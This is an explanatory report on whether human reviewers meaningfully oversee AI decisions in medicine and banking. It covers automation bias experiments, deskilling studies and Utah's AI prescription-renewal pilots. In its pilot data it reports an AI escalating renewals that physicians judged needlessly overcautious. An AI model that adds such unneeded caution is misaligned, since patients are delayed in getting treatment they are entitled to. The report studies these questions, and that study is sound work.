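| Total | 0.97 | 1.40 |

The patient is better off without the biopsy, but a doctor who gives equal weight to the consequences for herself will order it. With these figures, overriding is better for the patient when the chance of cancer is below about 4.8%, but better for patient and doctor combined only when it is below about 2%. When the chance is between those figures, patients have biopsies they would be better off without.

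The doctor has done her own assessment and still disagrees with the AI, so this isn't automation bias, and training her to spot errors wouldn't help. Making both choices take the same amount of work would help more, as the bank does in the earlier case file by requiring a written reason whichever way the analyst decides. The example doesn't show how often doctors give in, and a doctor who orders too many biopsies may also face complaints.

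The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and can't see how the AI reached its answer. Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but emergency departments often use risk scores that nobody regulates. In those departments, a busy doctor's review may have to stand in for a regulator's assessment.

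Three weeks later, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues agreed in a *Lancet* viewpoint that doctors lack the time to question AI outputs properly, and added that some harms are invisible to a person who reviews one case at a time (summary reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). Kroll and colleagues describe an example, a model that used past healthcare costs to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States had spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A doctor who saw one patient's score would have had little reason to suspect this, because the error only becomes clear when someone compares many patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues also warn that oversight which depends on a doctor always being available is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where each doctor has a very large number of patients.

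Doctors have an interest in this argument because they would benefit if developers and hospitals took on more liability. Medical Protection (2025), which supports doctors and dentists facing claims, similarly warned that treating the clinician as the ultimate safeguard overestimates human reliability. But the legal scholar Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, also concludes that giving physicians final responsibility doesn't reflect how modern medicine works, and cites a growing body of research showing that they are poorly prepared for the task.

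### Proof before adoption

Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the form of human oversight they propose. The public would then review an agency's reasons through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The benefits agency could have run such a test cheaply. It could have mixed 1,000 old claims that it knew were sound with unsound ones, run them all through the tool, and given reviewers the refusals. The tool would have wrongly refused about 60 of the sound claims. If the reviewers had caught six of those, the true share of wrongful refusals they catch would probably be between about 5% and 20%, far below the assumed 50%. The agency would then have had to improve the review or reject the tool.

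One test isn't enough, since reviewers are likely to be more alert during a trial than after a year of routine work. The agency could plant false recommendations among real cases to keep measuring reviewers' performance, but Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures makes operators stop trusting it. Instead, a second team could review a random sample of the cases without seeing the first team's decisions.

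A small clinic may not have enough patients for such a test and would have to rely on results from elsewhere. Kroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Boeing, which argued that a subsystem on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that nobody explained to pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and authorities grounded the fleet for more than a year. A clinic has a similar gap in its evidence if its patients or working conditions differ from those in the developer's trial.

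Green designed his proposal for government. A private bank has no electorate to approve its fraud model, though a regulator could examine the evidence. For healthcare, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose community-owned governance bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems. They also want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. A practical argument for moving liability is that if an AI tool regularly mistakes cysts for cancer, its developer can correct the problem for every patient, while a doctor can correct it only for her own.

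### Whether to fix the review or remove it

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this criticism and reply that it calls for better review. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature alone would not count. They would also have one person correct individual outputs while others look for patterns across many cases and retrain the system, which could catch the kind of error that the doctor with one patient's score cannot see. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that proposes giving clinicians what nominal oversight lacks, including time and authority.

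The critics accept much of this reply. Green writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight", and Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be one input among several in clinical discussions. Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and considers it reasonable to hold people to account because machines can't answer to society. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Most oversight rules let an organisation adopt a system once it has appointed a reviewer, whereas Green's proposal would require it to show that the reviewer helps. Showing that the reviewer has time and authority would not be enough, because a well-trained doctor with plenty of both could still approve the unnecessary biopsy to avoid liability.

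If testing shows that no affordable form of review works, the organisation can drop either the system or the reviewer. For failures too fast for a person to handle, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. By contrast, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argues, according to Medical Economics, that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. Evidence that reviewers fail doesn't show whether to drop the system or the reviewer, because reviewers can fail to improve a good system as well as a bad one.

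## The case for letting AI decide alone within tested limits

Some people would drop human review wherever tests show that the AI does the job well enough without it. Their main reason is that people can be harmed while waiting for an expert. If a patient's blood pressure tablets run out on a Friday and no doctor can approve more until Monday, she goes untreated for the weekend.

### What waiting for a person costs

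New patients in major American cities wait about 26 days on average for a doctor's appointment, according to survey data in Medical Economics (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Shortages may get worse. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a Utah hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

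A made-up example shows when a review isn't worth the wait. Suppose an AI that renews prescriptions makes two dangerous mistakes per 1,000 patients, a reviewer would catch one of them, and each day without medicine seriously harms 0.5 patients per 1,000. A review that takes more than two days then does more harm than good, while one that takes ten minutes is clearly worthwhile. The 26-day wait is therefore the wrong comparison when an AI has already prepared the file, because a doctor might approve it the same afternoon.

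Human decisions also vary. Two doctors can give the same patient different answers, and a doctor may be less careful at the end of a long shift. According to the Utah memorandum, ordinary renewals often pass through a queue, where a covering clinician approves them without looking closely at recent test results. An AI can run the same checks on every request at any hour, although a fault in those checks would affect every patient. A reviewer can also make a good system worse, as with the more accurate fraud model. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone beats people who use the same AI on some complex reasoning tasks.

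### Two automated decisions that people already accept

When a shopper taps a bank card, software approves or declines the payment almost at once, and no employee looks at it. If a bank handled a million card payments a day and an analyst spent six minutes on each, the reviews would take 100,000 hours a day. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would still take 1,000 hours, and those shoppers would have to wait at the till.

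People tolerate this because a wrong decline is usually easy to fix. The shopper can use another card, or confirm by text or phone that the payment is hers and try again. The £4,800 payment to the builder was different because the customer couldn't reach anyone until Monday. A decline can also be serious for a traveller with one card who needs a hotel room at midnight. If the software instead approves a thief's payment, British and American law generally require the bank to refund the customer.

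The other example is a test for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018, the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first device in the United States to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to retest in a year. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, the software identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

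Suppose a clinic uses software to test 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. The software refers 87 of them to a specialist, along with 90 people who don't need to go. The specialist examines the referred patients who attend, so the software is the sole check only on the people it sends home, including the 13 whose disease it missed. Without the software, a perfect specialist would find all 100 cases if everyone saw her, but only 50 if half of the patients with the disease kept their appointments. Using the software would find more than 50 if more than about 58% of the 87 saw her, which is plausible because the referral gives them a reason to go.

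The regulator also limited the test's use. The test is not suitable for people who have had laser treatment on their eyes, for example, and it screens for only one disease. A patient who treats a clear result as a full eye examination could have undiagnosed glaucoma.

By 2026, the Food and Drug Administration had authorised other products for the same task, and the debate had partly moved to payment. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that in July the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, proposed a new payment track for 21 software services, including AI for diabetic retinopathy. The law firm warns that paying per use could increase spending without clearly improving health, because autonomous software costs very little to run once it is built.

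### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing whether an AI can go further and renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to try new products. In October 2025, it signed a 12-month contract with a company called Doctronic, which the state published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

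A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software compares the photograph with Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records, and the patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. The software then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

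The pilot covers about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and asthma inhalers. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. It also proposed that patients taking apixaban, a blood thinner, answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a physician at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. The original list was probably too broad, since it was supposed to leave out drugs that need regular tests.

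Under the contract, a Utah physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they review only 5–10% of renewals each month. The AI would still not quite be the sole check, because a pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician, but the pharmacist doesn't have to repeat the medical assessment.

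Becker's reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. The contract instead sets the number at 250 patients across the whole pilot. If each patient renews one drug, that averages little more than one patient per drug, so some drugs could reach the later stages without a physician having reviewed any of their renewals in advance.

### What agreement with a physician can show

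The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

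| AI's output | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
| Escalated the case (280) | 193 | 87, where the physician thought escalation was overcautious |

The AI and the physician agreed in about 85% of cases. Assuming the physician would have renewed the 87 prescriptions in the overcautious group, software that recommended every renewal would have agreed with the physician in about 74%, so the AI is doing some useful sorting. But the physician wanted something more than a simple renewal in 258 cases, and the AI had recommended renewal in 65 of those, or about a quarter. An AI working alone would have sent those 65 prescriptions to the pharmacy.

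The physician may have been wrong to dispute some of the 65 renewals. A second physician reviewed them and usually agreed with the AI, which raised the share approved by at least one physician to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The disagreement between physicians supports the argument that human decisions vary. But the 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, which could raise the AI's score but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 agreed renewals and questioned 5% of them, there would have been about 33 more disputes. Fierce Healthcare adds that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

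The State of Utah's presentation to the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This would be strong evidence if they had investigated each case themselves instead of judging from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a hospital told a patient to stop taking a drug because her kidneys were failing, but the prescription is still active in the pharmacy records and she doesn't mention the hospital visit. The AI would recommend a renewal, and two physicians reading its notes would both agree. The pilot would record a success even though the drug could injure her.

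Agreement can show that the AI draws the same conclusion as a physician from the same facts, but not that it found the facts that mattered. To test that, a physician could interview a random sample of patients herself, with their full medical records and without seeing the AI's notes. Researchers could also check whether patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed were later hospitalized.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that ordinary care often lacks full records as well. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, using only the record on file. But the office concedes that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, that a local pharmacist may remember her, and that medical history matters most in long-term illness. It decided not to require access to full records, since that would exclude patients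 without a regular doctor. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and write down the reason if they decline.

### The dispute over the pilot

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter of 20 April objecting to the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The signatories asked for a suspension because a safe renewal involves reassessing the patient's dose, side effects and other medicines. A group of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

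The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. They added that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the state could cancel it if it missed safety benchmarks. This was a good answer about the patients Doctronic had in April, but a weaker one to the board's worry about renewals without a physician, which the contract allows later. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

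Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, is more sympathetic to the experiment. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she accepts that many patients struggle to reach a prescriber and that many long-term prescriptions change little. She thinks the pilot deserves careful analysis instead of outright dismissal. According to TechTarget, she objects that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear and that a vendor may change an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received.

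Doctronic's terms of service support the first criticism. The company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which doesn't name the insurer. Yet in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that the terms denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, and the state later told the licensing board that the terms had changed to clarify liability. The contract preserves patients' right to sue but protects physicians from professional discipline merely for being the named prescriber on an AI's renewal. The threat of losing a licence therefore gives them no reason to check the renewal.

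Her concern about later changes is also realistic. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they hope to add injected drugs once the system has proved safe, and that they can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. A less cautious system might serve patients better, but the earlier agreement figures would no longer apply to it.

The latest reports show no class of drugs in Utah for which AI can renew prescriptions without a physician's review. As of October 2026, a physician still had to approve every Doctronic renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About three months into the pilot, with physicians reviewing the AI's renewals, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but also lacked robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah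 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

### What the newer pilots add

Utah announced three more medical pilots on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions from an initial list of about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The state says this pilot improves on the original Doctronic agreement with clearer liability terms, better access to medical records and outside evaluation. Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to assign diagnoses and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first.

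Nolla Health's app goes beyond renewals and can select a patient's first prescription for acne from a restricted list of creams and other topical treatments. It scores the severity of the acne from photographs taken at five angles. At first, two physicians will review every prescription before it goes out. In later stages, physicians will review all cases after the prescriptions go out, and then a sample of at least 10%.

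Nolla must meet a numerical standard before moving to the next stage, as must Legion Health, which has a separate pilot for renewing psychiatric medication. Doctronic's contract requires the company to report agreement rates but doesn't set a pass mark.

| Pilot | Standard for ending review in advance |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | No pass mark in the contract |
| Legion Health | More than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests |
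| Nolla Health | At least 95% agreement, and no missed case that required immediate escalation |

The Legion figure comes from the Utah Department of Commerce, and the Nolla figure from Holland & Knight. Doctronic's 91% would fail both standards. Its 97% after a second opinion would meet Nolla's agreement rate but not Legion's. Nolla's added ban on missed escalations is useful because even when the agreement rate is high, one of the few disagreements could be dangerous.

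### The conditions for autonomy

The case for letting AI decide alone depends on conditions that the best examples largely meet. The task has to be narrow enough to test, such as detecting one eye disease. If a company adds to the drugs its system handles or makes the system less cautious, physicians should go back to reviewing its decisions in advance until they have measured how well the new version performs.

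The test also has to be large enough to find rare errors. Suppose one renewal in 500 is dangerous. The chance that 250 randomly chosen renewals include no dangerous ones is (1 − 1/500)^250, or about 61%, so a system with that fault would probably get through Doctronic's first stage without anyone noticing the fault. With 1,250 renewals, the chance falls to about 8%, but 1,000 of those renewals would have reached patients before a physician reviewed them. These figures also assume that the physician recognises every dangerous renewal.

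Escalation has to work even when the AI misjudges a case. If the AI alone decides which cases to escalate, it is the sole check on those it doesn't, such as payments it doesn't flag. Fixed rules can help. For example, Doctronic must send a case to a physician if pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point.

Someone also has to be able to reverse a mistake before it does much damage. A dose can't be reversed once a patient has taken it, but a 30-day supply limits how long an error continues. An unneeded month of cetirizine, an allergy tablet on Doctronic's list, is unlikely to hurt anyone. A month of apixaban, a blood thinner, could be dangerous for a patient who has started to bleed, and wrongly refusing it could leave another patient at risk of a stroke. It would therefore make sense to let AI decide alone on allergy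 tablets long before blood thinners.

Finally, an insurer or the firm has to pay when the AI injures someone. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 causes an injury that leads to $500,000 in damages. The expected cost is $50 per renewal, far more than Doctronic's $4 fee. A firm that had to pay in full would need to make the system safer, raise its price or keep a physician involved. With a $200 cap on damages, the same injuries would cost the firm two cents per renewal.

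## Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

A firm that keeps a physician to avoid paying for injuries benefits only if she notices the dangerous prescription renewals. In experiments, reviewers catch some of an AI's mistakes but miss many they would probably have avoided working alone. Researchers know much less about how well reviewers do in ordinary work, where the AI is wrong less often and a mistake can hurt someone.

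### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft. People with the computer missed events that it failed to report (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

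In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation complacency and automation bias both depend on attention. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the one that a machine usually handles well. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, reports that researchers have also observed automation bias in people with only one task, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation. The difficulty of checking the machine's output may matter too. The evidence on time pressure is mixed.

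When the AI is rarely wrong, an analyst who reads its flags carefully seldom finds a mistake. Each correct flag gives her more reason to expect the next to be correct. She is usually right, but she expects the same of the flags that are wrong.

An AI can also draw attention away from whatever it doesn't flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers may catch fewer of the cancers an AI misses when they use it than when they work alone.

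A suggestion that arrives first can become the starting point for the reviewer's own judgement, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists chose the correct rating:

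| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more advanced radiology trainees resisted automation bias better, though it tested only 20 trainees. Neither experiment shows how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in a clinic. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, and no patient depended on the answers.

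Disagreeing with an AI usually takes more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they thought well of AI.

Checking a suggestion also takes work. The harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to defer to it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI helps more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to repeat most of the reasoning. A bank analyst could face both situations. She can confirm in seconds that a payee is new, but she may need a long phone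 call to learn whether the payment is fraudulent.

Finally, the screen may show only the evidence that supports the suggestion. If a fraud alert lists only the suspicious features of a payment, an analyst who checks them will find them all true. Explanations can thus make people rely on an AI too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A reviewer may then be checking a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

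### Physicians who received planted mistakes

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. They should have been well prepared to catch errors, because they had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, as well as ordinary reference material.

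Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. According to the trial's registration on Veeva, a clinical trials site, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, giving credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

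| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases on which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the misled physicians scored about 62% on the other three, by either measure. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors may have had a larger effect on the physicians who read them.

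The trial was small, but it found a difference larger than the minimum it was designed to detect. The researchers had planned for 25 physicians in each group, which they expected to be enough to detect a difference of at least 8 percentage points (*Trust or Verify?*, AEA RCT Registry, 2025). With 22 in each group, they found an adjusted difference of 14 points. The trial doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it and untrained physicians might have done worse.

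### Whether the source of the advice matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A physician who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's notes might have done just as badly. If so, the result is about how doctors use advice in general, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for it.

The best test is to give people identical wrong advice and change only the label. Sánchez describes an experiment that did this with physicians, attributing the advice to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. The objection is therefore probably right about the psychology, at least for written advice on a difficult case.

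Qazi's control group received unaltered advice from ChatGPT instead of no advice, so some of the gap between the groups may come from that advice helping the control group. Suppose a physician would score 75% alone, 85% with correct advice and 65% with wrong advice. The two kinds of advice would produce a 20-point gap, even though the wrong advice lowered the score by only 10 points. A trial that also included physicians working without AI would separate the two effects.

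Other research suggests that at least some of the damage is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered participants' accuracy significantly below their baseline. The breast-screening readers also found fewer of the missed cancers with AI than without it.

The objection changes the explanation for why reviewers miss the AI's mistakes, but the deployer still has largely the same problem. If a bank hires an analyst to catch a model's mistakes, it doesn't help the bank that a colleague's mistakes would have misled her just as much. The objection does mean, though, that replacing the AI with a junior employee who prepares the recommendations wouldn't remove the weakness. The bank would still need the analyst to form her own view.

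### Physicians who could see the results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers lose trust in an AI once they see that it is wrong, using two experiments on a made-up disease and drug. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

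The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in either group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered whether they received the drug or not, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
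|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Worthless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Worthless drug: average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians rated the drug almost correctly for patients with the less favourable label, but left about 13 of those 30 patients untreated. Treatment would have raised each untreated patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the group lost between six and seven recoveries. The same calculation gives fewer than two for the other group, so a meaningless label would have led to about five more lost recoveries in the less favoured group.

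The second experiment shows how a suggestion can shape the evidence that people later use to judge it. On average, physicians treated about 23 of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and about 16 of them recovered. They treated about 11 of the others, and about eight recovered. Someone who counts successes would conclude that the drug works better for the first group. The drug does nothing, but to discover this a physician has to compare the treated patients with the untreated ones, who recovered just as often. Consistent with this explanation, physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it more highly.

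A bank analyst usually has worse evidence than these physicians. If she blocks a payment, she may never find out whether it was legitimate. The customer might complain or pay the builder another way. An analyst who hears only about the frauds she stopped will think the model is better than it is.

Vinas and colleagues offer a more charitable interpretation of the results. Doctors normally work with classifications that other people have tested, and trusting one can be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and there is no other information. The physicians probably assumed that somebody had validated the AI. Also, no group saw patients without labels, so the experiments don't show how well physicians would have learned on their own. But by the end the physicians had 60 outcomes to learn from, and trusting a system they assumed had been tested doesn't explain why they rated a worthless drug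 as moderately effective.

The physicians' opinions of AI didn't predict how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task that did not emphasise AI, which further supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Hiring sceptical reviewers may therefore help less than it seems.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

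A reviewer who relies on AI for months may also become worse at finding problems without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, which would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000.

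The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI might reduce doctors' performance without it, according to HMP Global Learning Network. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and Sánchez notes that a change in the season or the mix of patients could have contributed. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which makes the result harder to dismiss but doesn't rule out other differences.

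A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured skill by the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

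| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Three of the six experienced doctors found more polyps at the end than at the beginning, and three found fewer.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients while researchers measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the Polish study may have overestimated the effect. It found that the odds of detecting an adenoma fell by 31%, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. For experienced doctors in Norway, the plausible range ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise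 in the odds of finding a polyp. A decline of 15% or 20% would fit both studies.

Learning with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in their later work than doctors who had trained without it. The study had only six doctors, so the difference could easily come from the individuals rather than their training. Pedersen and colleagues also had little data on some of the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 procedures or fewer after the AI was removed.

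People disagree about how much a loss of skill would matter. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described one side as asking who cares, if doctors with AI find more cancer overall. The other side would reply that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale without proper supervision. The total number of cancers found matters most for a hospital that always has the AI running. But a hospital that relies on doctors to find what the AI misses, or to take over when it fails, should measure how well they work without the AI.

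### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public, used a similar design in which participants made their own identification before receiving AI advice. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at rates of 3.9% and 9.0% in the two samples. These rates are much lower than the error rates in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to answering first.

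A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit from having clinicians give their own answers before they saw the AI's. Those who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's answers first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's answers first scored about nine points higher.

This is weaker evidence against the remedy than it looks, because the AI in the trial was usually right and clinicians who deferred to it would have scored well. The trial measured how much independent judgement lowers scores when the advice is good. An organisation also needs to know how much independent judgement protects people when the advice is bad, and to measure that, the researchers would have had to compare the two orders on cases where the AI was wrong.

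The clinicians who judged first were still willing to change their minds. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They took only about a minute longer per case on average, or about a minute and a half excluding six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. If a bank's analysts worked this way, the bank could also keep both answers and see how often each analyst abandoned a correct view because of the AI.

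Another remedy is to warn reviewers when the AI may be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (posted June 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations for all participants. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was a rating of the recommendation for the current case, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families.

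Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be anything from trivial to large. Those physicians saw both cues, so the trial can't show which one helped. The light is more likely to have helped, because physicians can't tell from a general accuracy figure which recommendation to doubt.

The light may also work less well on an AI's own mistakes. The researchers added these errors deliberately, so the three models that rated the recommendations had no particular reason to make the same ones. In ordinary use, the other models may make the same mistake as ChatGPT, and the physician will then see a green light beside a wrong answer. She might trust the answer more than she would have without a light. A second trial could test this by using errors that ChatGPT made by itself.

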